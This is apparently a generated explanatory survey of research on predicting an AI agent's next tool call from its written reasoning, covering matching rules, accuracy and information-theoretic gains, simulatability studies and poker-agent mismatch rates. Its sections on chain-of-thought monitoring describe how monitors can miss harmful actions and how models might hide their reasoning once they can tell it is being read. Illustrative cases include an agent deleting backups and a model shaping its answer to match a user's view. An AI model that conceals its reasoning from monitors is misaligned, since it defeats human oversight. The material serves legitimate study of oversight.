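# Predicting an AI agent's next action from its written reasoning

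## How an agent reasons, acts and is read by a second model

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It acts on software or the physical world, receives the result, and acts again. Before many of its actions, it writes about what to do next, and this text is called its reasoning, or chain of thought. Because the text comes before the action, a second model can read it and predict the action, and a program can compare the prediction with what the agent does. Researchers use this comparison to study how closely an agent's reasoning and actions agree, and it might also serve as a safety check.

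In an invented example, a company asks an agent to archive last year's invoices. After listing the contents of the finance folder, the agent writes: "The 2025 invoices are all in one folder, and the archive folder already exists. I'll move invoices_2025 into the archive." It then calls a file tool, `move_file`, with the source `/finance/invoices_2025` and the destination `/finance/archive/invoices_2025`.

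Before the call runs, the software around the agent holds it back and sends the agent's reasoning, without the call, to a second model, the reader. The reader also receives the folder listing and the list of available tools. It predicts a `move_file` call with the same source and destination as the agent's. The call the reader predicts from the reasoning is called the implied action. The call the agent emitted is called the executed action, even before it runs. The software compares the two, finds that they match, and lets the move go ahead.

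If the agent had written the same sentences but then called `delete_file` on the same folder, the software would have found a mismatch, which is a step where the action implied by the reasoning differs from the one executed under a stated matching rule. Even in this simple case, the result can depend on the rule. If the reader had given the destination as `/finance/archive/`, without the folder's name, only a strict rule would count a mismatch.

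### The agent loop

The step above is one turn of a loop that goes back to *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues. An ordinary agent picks each action from a fixed set A. *ReAct* enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is everything the model can express in language. An item from L, called a "thought", changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation, but it joins the context from which the model produces its next thought or action. So writing "I'll move invoices_2025" doesn't move anything, but the sentence is in the context when the model writes the call and can influence it.

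In this scheme, the model uses thoughts to break a goal into parts, pull facts out of search results, track progress and deal with things that went wrong. On long tasks, Yao and colleagues let the model choose when to write a thought. As a result, much of the reasoning doesn't state an action, and some actions have no reasoning directly before them.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, describes the loop as developers now build it. The developer lists the tools and the form their arguments must take. The model replies with a structured request containing a tool's name and a JSON object (labelled values in a standard text format) that holds the arguments. The developer's program runs the operation and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Because the model doesn't run the operation itself,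 a comparison can be made after it sends the request and before the program acts on it. Developers can't always do this, because Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. The developer then usually receives the request and the result together, too late to stop the operation.

A click has the same form as a file call, but its arguments are harder to predict from prose. In an example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model has received a screenshot of a desktop and writes that it will open the web browser to find a picture of a cat. It then emits `left_click` with the coordinate [512, 742], which is 512 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 742 from the top. The sentence doesn't include those numbers, so a reader needs the screenshot to find the browser's icon. The matching rule also has to accept other points on the icon, because clicking them would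 also open the browser.

The same response contains a second action, a request for a new screenshot, which the sentence doesn't cover. Models can return a batch of actions (click, type, take a screenshot), so one short piece of reasoning may precede several calls. When developers want a human to confirm consequential actions, Anthropic advises them to place that check before each action in the batch. For the same reason, it makes sense for a program that compares predictions with calls to check each action separately.

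### Where the reasoning sits in the output

Some developers provide the reasoning as the model wrote it. DeepSeek returns it in a separate field alongside the tool call. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* shows a run in which a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model writes that it needs the date first and must then call the weather function, and it calls `get_date`. Once it has the date, it writes "Now I'll call the weather function for Hangzhou" and calls `get_weather` with Hangzhou and the date 2026-04-20. OpenAI's gpt-oss models also expose their raw reasoning, in a separate channel. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), these models can make tool calls during the reasoning as well as after it, so a reader predicting a call has to cut the text off before that call.

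Outsiders see less of the reasoning from the companies' hosted models. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes blocks of reasoning that arrive before the answer. These blocks contain at most a summary written by a different model, and on many Claude models they are empty unless the developer asks for the summary. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers can also request a summary of the reasoning but cannot see the raw text.

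Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four tiers of access: the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation that an interface shows to users. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortion. A summary, for example, may drop hedges and changes of mind and so look more coherent than the original reasoning. If the invoice agent had wavered between moving the folder and copying it, and the summary kept only the move, a reader would confidently predict a move. If that prediction failed, nobody could tell from the summary whether the agent or the summariser was responsible.

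Sometimes an agent acts without writing any new reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives the example of a sales question for which the model plans at the start to multiply 150 by 50 and then check the database. If the model does not reason between calls, the database query follows the multiplication with no new text before it. A second model can still expect the query if it keeps the earlier plan, but the current step alone gives it no reasoning to predict from.

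### Extracting, predicting and judging

Reading an agent's reasoning can mean three different tasks, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

In the invoice example, the reader's task is extraction. The agent announces an action in its reasoning, and the reader translates it into the tool's own terms. This is harder than searching for verbs, because the agent also mentions actions it doesn't plan to take next. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) gives a poker example: "I could call here, but raising is stronger". A program that takes the first move named would return a call, but the stated choice is a raise. Similarly, the opening reasoning in the DeepSeek run names two functions, and only the first is the next action.

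Announcements also lean on their surroundings. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, study agents that operate phones, where reasoning such as "click the confirm button below" means nothing without the screen. They therefore define the implied action as

f(c) = arg max over a of P(a | c, H, o)

Here c is the reasoning, H the history of earlier steps and o the current screenshot. The reader returns the action a that it rates most probable given all three. It decodes deterministically, so the same input yields the same prediction. But a capable reader might pick the confirm button from the screenshot alone, so a correct prediction does not show that the reasoning contributed anything.

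A reader has to predict the next action, rather than extract it, when the reasoning doesn't announce one. Had the invoice agent written only "Good, the archive folder exists", a reader that knew the task could still infer from the circumstances that `move_file` was likely to come next. *Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts the next tool call even before the agent has written its reasoning for it. To save time, the system starts running the predicted call early and keeps the result if the agent later emits a call with the same name and arguments. A wrong guess wastes some computation but gives no reason to suspect the agent. It may mean only that the situation left more than one sensible next step, whereas a miss in extraction means that the agent departed from what it wrote or that the reader misread it.

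Judging an action means deciding whether it is acceptable. A monitor does this by reading some record of the agent's work and comparing it with a standard that the reasoning does not supply, such as what the user permitted or what damage the action would cause. An action can be foreseeable from the reasoning but unacceptable, or acceptable even though the reasoning gave no sign of it.

A harmful action can be easy to predict. Suppose an agent asked to free disk space writes, "The backups take up the most room. I'll delete the backups folder." The second model predicts a `delete_file` call on that folder, and the agent makes that call. The company loses its backups, but the comparison shows no mismatch.

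The reader can fail to predict a harmless action. For example, the invoice agent writes, "I should check which files are from 2025 before I move anything," and the reader predicts a call that lists the folder. The agent instead searches for file names containing "2025", which gives it the same information and changes no files. The comparison records a mismatch, although both actions are equally safe.

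Published definitions do not always separate whether an action follows the agent's stated intent from whether it is a good choice. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines an action mismatch as an executed action that contradicts, or does not align with, the intent in the preceding reasoning step, which is close to the definition used for the invoice step. But the accompanying check also covers whether the tool suits the task and whether the action advances it. An agent that announces a pointless search and then runs it would fail this check, even though any reader could have predicted the call. Mismatch rates measured this way include poor choices as well as departures from stated intent, so they are not comparable with rates that count only the departures.

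### Faithfulness and monitorability

Accurate predictions from an agent's written reasoning do not establish its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects the computation that produced the action. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and critics can nearly always find some input on which it goes wrong. Li and colleagues give a demanding definition with two conditions: the model's activations (the internal values it computes as it runs) must encode the content of the reasoning step, and that encoding must causally contribute to the output.

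Reasoning can predict an action without meeting the second condition. Suppose the word "archive" in the company's request settled the `move_file` call before the agent wrote anything, and the agent then wrote two sentences of the kind that usually precede such a call. The request would cause both the sentences and the call. The reader would predict the call correctly every time, even though the agent would have made the same call without the sentences.

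Jacovi and Goldberg give a starker, hypothetical example of a system that is supposed to highlight the words that drove a model's output. It actually highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who see the highlights would get better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached them.

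On a rival view, prediction is the proper test of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes to call an explanation faithful if people who have seen it get better at predicting what the model does on "related inputs". This brings faithfulness close to simulatability, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes as how well humans can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. The choice of related inputs matters. The invoice agent gave the archive folder's existence as one reason for the move. If that reason matters, the agent should act differently when the folder is missing, perhaps by creating it first. Predicting that change is a stronger test than predicting the call that comes straight after "I'll move invoices_2025". Passing it still shows only that the text tracks the behaviour, not that the text, or what it describes,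 produced it.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of interest in an agent's behaviour from what it can observe. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable for a class of monitors when a monitor in that class detects the property more accurately than a baseline on cases set aside for testing. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the agent, and evidence that reasoning is faithful does not establish that the behaviour is monitorable, or vice versa. A weak monitor may fail to understand faithful reasoning about a subtle flaw in a program. If an agent writes "I'll delete the backups folder", a monitor can predict the deletion even if the choice was fixed before the agent wrote the sentence.

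*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores reasoning on legibility (whether a human can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output). It deliberately excludes from both scores whether the reasoning and the final answer agree, so a high score on either doesn't guarantee that the next action will match the text.

### Why written reasoning seemed worth reading

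*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, makes the best-known case for reading a model's written reasoning. It concerns monitors, systems that flag suspicious reasoning so that someone can block or review the action, but its argument also applies to prediction. The first part of the argument is necessity. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves upward through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it out as text and reads it in again. Long chains of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written reasoning, which works as a kind of memory. The second part is propensity, meaning that models often write their reasoning out even when they could manage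 without it.

Moving a folder doesn't take a long chain of steps, so the agent in the invoice example would have written its reasoning out of propensity, which is less dependable than necessity. Many single tool calls are probably like this. The argument from necessity applies more strongly to the plan behind a long, difficult task than to each call within it. Necessity also doesn't guarantee that the agent writes down everything relevant. Korbak and colleagues accept that harmless-looking text could accompany harmful reasoning that stays inside the model.

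They called the opportunity fragile because it depends on how developers build and train models. More training that rewards only correct results could let the text drift from readable language. Rewarding the text for looking good could make it a worse record of how the model reaches its decisions, and rewarding the final answers for looking good might do the same indirectly. New architectures could let models reason at length without writing any of it down. Models might also learn to hide their reasoning once they can tell that someone is reading it. The industry's view had changed little by January 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommended such monitoring as one of several layers of defence and warned that development choices could easily destroy it.

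## How to score the prediction and what the reasoning adds to it

A second model can often guess an agent's next action from the task and the current screen alone. Researchers measure what the written reasoning adds by scoring the model's predictions with and without it. Both scores depend on what counts as a correct prediction and which steps are included.

### Implied actions and matching rules

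Dong and colleagues define the implied action as the one the reader rates most probable given the reasoning c, the history H and the observation o: f(c) = arg max over a of P(a | c, H, o). The formula yields an action even when the reasoning names none, but it doesn't show how close the choice was. A reader that gives `move_file` a probability of 51% and `copy_file` 49% returns the same answer as one that gives `move_file` 99%. Real readers also only approximate the formula, because they write the predicted call one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and take the most probable token at each point, which doesn't always produce the most probable call.

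In the invoice example, suppose the reader predicts a `move_file` call from `/finance/invoices_2025` to `/finance/archive/`. The table shows how three matching rules would score that prediction against three calls the agent might make.

| Executed action | Same tool name | Same tool, identical arguments | Same effect on the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move_file` to `/finance/archive/invoices_2025` | match | mismatch | match |
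| `move_file` to `/finance/trash/invoices_2025` | match | mismatch | mismatch |
| `run_command` with a shell command that moves the folder into the archive | mismatch | mismatch | match |

Comparing only tool names misses the move to the trash, which is the one the company would care about. Requiring identical arguments catches it, but also flags the same destination written differently. Comparing effects gives the most sensible results here, but it requires either a program that models what every tool does or a copy of the file system to try both calls on.

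A predicted click can be scored as correct if it falls within a fixed distance of the actual click, but a distance that suits a large button may include the neighbouring icon on a crowded toolbar. Accepting any point inside the same element as the actual click avoids this, provided the scoring program has each element's boundaries.

The choice of scoring rule also changes how useful the reasoning appears. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had one language model predict other models' answers to questions about a text, then scored the same predictions by exact match and by word overlap. Seeing Mistral-7B's reasoning improved predictions of its answers by 18.4 points under exact match and 22.4 points under word overlap.

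### Steps the reader cannot parse

Some steps yield no prediction. The agent may have written nothing or weighed several actions without choosing one, or the reader may have returned something that isn't a valid call. Suppose that in a log of 1,250 steps, the reader makes no prediction for 250 and predicts 930 of the other 1,000 correctly. Its accuracy is 93% on the steps with a prediction and 74.4% on all steps.

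The 250 omitted steps probably differ from the rest, so leaving them out could distort the accuracy score. Steps on which an agent hesitates or writes nothing are likely to be among the hardest to predict, and perhaps among the most interesting. A report of prediction accuracy should therefore give the share of steps for which the reader returned a usable action (the coverage) and explain why the others are missing.

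An agent's changes of mind are a common source of parsing errors. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) used a language model to label steps where an agent proposed an action and then dropped it. Even though the sample included only steps with some reasoning and an action that a program could parse, an independent review confirmed just 40 of 60 such labels. Most of the errors occurred when an agent planned to search several places in order and the model mistook the choice of a starting point for a change of mind. A reader that extracts the next action can misread the same passages.

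To test their automatic reader, Dong and colleagues asked two experts to label each sampled step, and discarded any step that the experts disagreed on or that either found undecidable. Steps were usually undecidable because the benchmark's reference action was wrong or the reasoning was badly incomplete. The reader's measured reliability therefore applies to the clearer steps.

Coverage also matters for comparisons. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* separately reports how often a judge guessed, how accurate those guesses were, and the overall accuracy. Otherwise, an explanation that only leads a judge to guess more often could be mistaken for one that makes the guesses more accurate.

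### The gain from reasoning

The gain from reasoning is the difference between two accuracies on the same steps:

gain = accuracy given (c, H, o) − accuracy given (H, o)

In the invented log, the reader returned an action for 1,000 steps. If it predicts 780 of them correctly from the context alone and 930 with the reasoning, the gain is 93% − 78%, or 15 percentage points. The reasoning cuts the reader's errors from 220 to 70, a reduction of 68%.

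*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this second figure the normalised gain, which is the gain divided by the error rate without the explanation, here 0.15/0.22. It makes comparisons between easy and hard settings fairer, because a reader that is right 90% of the time without the explanation can gain at most 10 percentage points. It is unstable when the context-only reader makes few errors. If that reader misses 10 of 1,000 steps, three lucky guesses raise it by 30 percentage points.

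Both figures are net, so a gain of 150 steps could mean that the reasoning corrected 150 predictions and spoiled none, or corrected 190 and spoiled 40. Anyone relying on the reader needs to know which, because the spoiled predictions are the steps where the reasoning misled it.

Routine steps also make the gain in accuracy look smaller. If 600 of the 1,000 steps are file listings that the reader predicts correctly with or without the reasoning, its accuracy on the other 400 rises from 45% to 82.5%. That is a gain of 37.5 points, compared with 15 points over all 1,000 steps. The share of errors removed is 68% whether or not the file listings are counted.

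In a context-only prediction, the agent reasons as usual, but the reader predicts its action without seeing the reasoning. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) describes agents that can either write reasoning at a turn before acting or act directly. Making an agent act directly is a different experiment, because the agent may do something else without its reasoning.

In that paper's notation, the context before each turn includes the reasoning from all earlier turns. A reader with this history can use a plan from an earlier turn, so the gain measures only what the current step's reasoning adds. Removing the earlier reasoning too would show how much the agent's written reasoning helps over the whole task. The two gains can differ widely, so researchers should state which reasoning they removed.

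### An information-theoretic version

Accuracy registers only the reader's first choice. Conditional mutual information also registers how far the reasoning shifts the probabilities:

I(A; C | H, O) = E[ log P(A | C, H, O) − log P(A | H, O) ]

The capital letters stand for the action, reasoning, history and observation as they vary from step to step, and E is the average over steps. Suppose the probability of `move_file` is 0.6 given the context alone, and the sentence "I'll move invoices_2025" raises it to 0.95. If the agent then makes that call, the step contributes log(0.95/0.6), or about 0.46 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The average is zero when the reasoning adds no information about the action beyond what the context gives.

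Reasoning can be informative without improving accuracy. Suppose an agent moves the folder in 80% of comparable situations. Given its reasoning, the probability of a move is 99% in half of those situations and 61% in the other half. A move is the best guess in both halves, so the reader is right 80% of the time with or without the reasoning. But the reader needs the reasoning to tell the near-certain guesses from the doubtful ones.

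*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) connects accuracy gain to mutual information. It proves a bound for any property that depends on a model's prompt and output, such as the agent's action. For an ideal reader, which knows the agent's true probabilities, the accuracy gain lies between zero and √(2I), where I is the mutual information. A gain of 15 points therefore requires at least 0.15²/2, or about 0.011 nats. That is very little, so the bound mainly shows that reasoning with no information about the action cannot help an ideal reader.

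Real readers don't know the agent's true probabilities and have to estimate them. Anwar and colleagues call the average divergence between the true probabilities and the reader's estimates the information gap. Because of this gap, a reader may extract less information than the text contains. The gap disappears if the reader is the agent's own model, but that model's success wouldn't show that another model or a person could read the text.

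A real reader can also gain more from the reasoning than an ideal one. If the screen fully determines the sensible action, an ideal reader gains nothing from the reasoning, but a weak reader who can't work out the action gains a lot by copying it from the reasoning. The measured gain therefore depends on the reader's weaknesses as well as on the content of the reasoning, which complicates nearly every experiment described below.

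Reasoning can help a reader predict an action without helping them judge whether the action is acceptable. Anwar and colleagues split the information about an output into information about a property of interest and information about everything else in the output. Suppose the property is whether an action deletes anything, and the agent writes "Next I'll deal with the 2025 folder". This reveals which folder the action will affect, but perhaps not whether the agent will move or delete it. In that case, the reader can predict the call better, but the sentence doesn't help a monitor detect deletions.

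To estimate the mutual information, Anwar and colleagues have a model write 16 chains of thought for the same prompt. They compare an output's probability given the chain that preceded it with its average probability across all 16 chains. The estimate can't exceed log 16, about 2.8 nats, and it requires access to the model's probabilities, which an outsider may not have. A chain that merely contained an excerpt of the output would also score well.

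### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Before researchers compared predictions with and without explanations for agents, they did so in work on simulatability. In forward simulation, an observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, such as a `move_file` call from "I'll move invoices_2025". In counterfactual simulation, the observer also sees the output and predicts what the model would do with a changed input, such as one with no archive folder.

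Forward simulation is a poor test of an explanation that simply states the output, because the observer can copy it. Stating the output helps someone predict an agent's next action, but it makes it harder for researchers to test whether the explanation conveys how the model decides. Counterfactual simulation reduces this problem by asking the observer about a case that the explanation doesn't cover.

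Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, describe some of the early work. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal evaluated explanations by whether they helped people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. That year, Hase and other colleagues automated such tests for explanations written in ordinary language. Yanda Chen and colleagues applied counterfactual simulation to large language models in 2023, but they scored only predictions made with the explanation. The 2026 studies again compared predictions made with and without it.

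### How much explanations helped in 2026

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 18 language models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five models then predicted how each of the 18 would answer a similar question, usually a real case from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. They made each prediction twice, once from the original question and answer alone and once with the explanation added. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, their average accuracy without explanations ranged from 64% to 75%, depending on the model they were predicting. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, eliminating 11% to 37% of the errors.

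Stronger predictors gained less. Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%. Some of the gain came from predictors less often expecting a changed answer when the answer stayed the same. Qwen3-32B made this error in 39% of those cases without an explanation and in 20% with one.

Explanations could also mislead. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. A reader who believed this explanation would have predicted that GPT-5.2 would also not swerve when the experimenters swapped the men and women, but it chose to swerve.

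Even a perfect predictor would make some errors if a model answered inconsistently, but this randomness accounted for only part of the remaining error. For Qwen3-32B, explanations removed about 36% of the prediction errors, while always predicting the model's most likely answer would have removed 78%.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* used general-knowledge yes/no questions and follow-ups that changed a word, a quantity or an assumption. The model's step-by-step reasoning raised a weaker judge's accuracy by an average of 0.30 and a stronger judge's by 0.15. Without an explanation, the weaker judge scored only 0.405 on follow-ups that supplied extra facts, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. It probably declined to guess on many of them. If so, part of its large gain came from answering more often.

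The 28 people in the same study improved only from 0.614 to 0.634, which could be chance in a study of this size, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations made them much surer but hardly more accurate, which is the more worrying result for anyone who plans to have people supervise agents by reading their reasoning.

#### Information about the model or about the task

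An explanation may help because it reveals how the model decides, or because it contains facts that would help anyone with the task. Swapping in another model's explanation separates these two effects. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the models' own explanations removed 30% to 36% of the predictors' errors, averaged by model family. Explanations of the same answer by models from other families removed 28% to 33%. Hong and Roth found a wider difference. Llama-3-8B's reasoning improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points, and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. In both studies, most of the benefit remained when the reasoning came from a different model than the one being predicted.

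The studies differ on which kind of text helps most. Hong and Roth gave their judge pairs of questions about the same passage. Reasoning that a model had written before its answer added 18 to 24 points, while explanations it wrote afterwards added only 3 to 4. This may be because detailed reasoning about one question can bring out facts that also settle the other. In the yes/no study, there was hardly any difference between the two kinds of text. For the Qwen 3 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the short explanations addressed to users were more useful than the raw reasoning, which was more than five times as long. Given these mixed results, nobody can infer the value of an agent's raw reasoning from a study of polished explanations.

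#### Training models to be predictable

Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that helps a simulator, their term for the predicting model. In one set of experiments, they inserted a cue into a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The simulator read the model's reasoning and predicted what the model would answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning until the simulator succeeded or ten attempts had passed. They then trained the model to prefer reasoning that led to a correct prediction over the failed attempts.

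A second simulator received only the question and the answer, and its accuracy served as the baseline. The difference in accuracy between the two simulators showed whether the reasoning helped or harmed prediction.

Training raised the score on cues by about 35 points. This score combines the share of influential cues the simulator detects with the share of harmless cues it does not flag. On questions about logical entailment, detection rose from 12% to 87%, and false positives stayed below 3%. In one case, the user told gpt-oss-120b that eating a husband's last donut was probably fine. Before training, the model's reasoning reached the same view without attributing it to the user. After training, the model wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

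On more varied counterfactual questions generated by a language model, accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and the reasoning contributed less than that. On two of the four datasets (everyday moral judgements and law), the baseline simulator without the reasoning also improved, because training had made the model's answers easier to predict. On the other two, the gap between the simulators with and without the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one and from 1.5 to 3 points on the other. Training on cues also didn't carry over to the generated questions, and it helped little when a cue suggested that an answer was wrong rather than right.

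#### Behaviour on ordinary prompts

Planted cues make the cause of an answer easy to check, but real prompts contain many possible causes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to real users. For example, Gemma-3-27B wrote in one response that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. An investigating agent edited the prompt and sampled new responses. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named `max` and `min`, and in 1 of 30 when they were named `a` and `b`.

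For each such edit, the task is to predict whether it would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted the answer as yes if the edit moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 points, and as no if it moved the rate by at most 15. Five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, made these predictions from the transcript alone and then with the model's own explanation added.

Explanations from untrained models did not help. Karvonen and colleagues then trained models on explanations taken from the investigations. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones worse. These explanations were confident about specific edits but often wrong, and capable simulators that would have judged well from the transcript alone made mistakes by relying on them.

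Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the contrast with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* comes from the tasks, since explaining a decision about a table of patient data is easier than explaining a strange mistake in an open-ended conversation. The results also fit the pattern that weaker readers gain more from seeing the reasoning. They also show that a strong reader can predict less accurately with the reasoning than without it, which would not show up in a study with only weak readers.

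In one of their examples, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma made a tool call for the goals of the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the default value of a different tool. A predictor that saw only the transcript gave a 56% chance that changing this default would change the call, which it did. When the predictor was then given descriptions of Gemma's internal activations, which suggested that the model was thinking of famous streamers, its estimate fell to 32%.

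Written reasoning can also omit what causes an action. In a separate run with Qwen3-8B, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model portrayed Wilson as seeking peace in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 of the 30 its reasoning didn't mention how it would portray him. When the experimenters replaced his name with a fictional one, the peaceful portrayal appeared in only 3 of 30 responses. Wilson's name was behind the pattern, but a reader couldn't have learned that from the reasoning.

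### Simulators that solve the task themselves

Strong readers gain little from the explanations, so they may hardly use them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) examined this with text classifiers, models that assign a biography to an occupation, for instance, or label a film review "positive" or "negative". Four language models with up to about 15 billion parameters acted as simulators and predicted the classifier's label for new texts.

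Every prompt described the task and, in the main experiments, named the classes. Some prompts contained nothing else, while others added examples of the classifier's predictions, explanations, or both. The explanations were concepts the classifier had learned, words that had strongly influenced a prediction, or reasons in prose. The new texts never came with an explanation, so the simulator had to learn how the classifier behaved from the earlier material.

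Poché and colleagues chose the new texts so that the classifier had mislabelled half of them. A simulator that always gave the correct label would therefore score 0.5. Simulators given only the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, a simulator must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors, since 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. These simulators had seen none of the classifier's predictions, so the texts that misled the classifier must often have misled them too.

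Explanations then added little. For Qwen-3.5-9B, concepts and highlighted words produced statistically significant gains, but these were small compared with the variation between settings. Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 behaved similarly, and these three simulators agreed with one another on about 85% of predictions. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern.

The quality of an explanation hardly seemed to affect simulators' scores. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for dentists with terms such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "scholarship", "professor" and "faculty". Simulators scored 0.712 with either method.

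Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators probably relied mainly on their own knowledge of the task. Explanations made the clearest difference when simulators had to distinguish labels such as anger and annoyance, where that knowledge helped least. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate another model generally lowered its score. Poché and colleagues do not claim that simulators ignored the explanations, and uninformative explanations could have produced some of the same results.

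An earlier protocol, ConSim, tries to block the shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as Class_0 and Class_1, so the simulator doesn't know which class each label stands for. But an explanation can reveal this. Poché and colleagues made an explanation that only names the class, for example by pairing a prediction of Class_0 with the concept "surgeon". It contains nothing about how the classifier decides, yet it scored higher than every other concept method. Disguising the word wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a synonym or description would reveal the same thing.

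They recommend testing on more of the model's errors, adding a baseline explanation that only leaks the label, and choosing tasks that the simulator can't solve from what it already knows. They also advise using several simulators and enough repeated runs, and reporting effect sizes as well as significance. Their own simulators were fairly small and didn't reason before answering. Larger simulators might make better use of explanations, or need them even less.

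### From questions and labels to agents

None of these experiments measured the gain in predicting an agent's next action. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and Poché and colleagues studied classification. Hong and Roth's two studies covered question answering, and Hase and Potts used questions with two options. Karvonen and colleagues came closest, but only about 9% of their main prompt collection consisted of agent transcripts, and the task was to predict the effect of an edit.

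These gains may be larger or smaller when predicting an agent's actions. A reader has a good chance of guessing the answer to a yes/no question, while a tool call can have thousands of possible arguments, so the reasoning can add more. Agents also often state their next action outright, so the reader only has to extract it. But many steps are routine, and a reader that knows the task can predict them from the history alone.

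The shortcuts that Poché and colleagues found are likely to matter for agents too. A capable reader can work out the sensible next step from the context alone, and it will be right whenever the agent takes that step. The informative steps are those where the agent does something else, and an evaluation should include enough of them to score separately. A simple program that returns the last tool named in the reasoning would be a useful second baseline. If it scores as well as the reader, the agent is stating its calls in the reasoning and the reader is only copying them.

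## Stated decisions and the tool calls or moves that follow

It is easiest to check whether an agent did what it wrote when it picks from a short list of moves, because a program can compare two named moves without deciding how close two clicks or file paths need to be. Even so, published rates at which agents fail to act on what they wrote range from under 1% to more than half. Much of that variation is due to the studies comparing different things.

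### Poker agents that state their decision

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each play 200 hands of Texas Hold'em poker, with copies of the same model in all four seats. The instructions differed by seat. In one seat, the model had to reason step by step about its cards, the odds and its opponents, write a line such as `DECISION: call`, and then give its action as a JSON object. The line could name only a fold, check, call or raise. In two further runs, one with Haiku and one with DeepSeek, the model had to write the line in all four seats.

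A mismatch was a decision where the line and the JSON object gave different moves. For comparison, Wang tried a phrase parser, a simple program that searches the agent's prose for wording such as "should raise" or "best to call" and takes the last match.

| Model | Mismatches, using the decision line | Share of decisions with a readable line | Mismatches, using the phrase parser | Share of decisions the phrase parser could read |
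|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 95% | 26.4% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 100% | 22.0% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | 62% | too few to measure | 0.7% |

The comparison is cleanest for Flash-Lite, which made 441 decisions in the seat with the decision line, 8 of them (1.8%) mismatches. The phrase parser could read about 335 of those decisions and reported about 74 mismatches. Even if it caught all 8 real ones, roughly nine in ten of the mismatches it reported were false. For Haiku, the widths of the confidence intervals suggest that the two rates come from different runs, so the different instructions could explain part of the gap.

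### Why the last action mentioned is often the wrong one

A parser that predicts the last action named in an agent's reasoning works when the agent ends on its choice, but fails when the agent states its choice and then explains what it rejected. In one logged hand, Haiku decided to call and then added, "Raising is not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents." The parser would predict a raise and record a mismatch, even though Haiku called as it had decided.

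Remarks about an opponent's likely raise, or about what to do on a later card, cause the same problem. Choosing the first action mentioned instead only shifts the errors to sentences that begin with the rejected option. A better program has to recognise negation, comparison and conditions.

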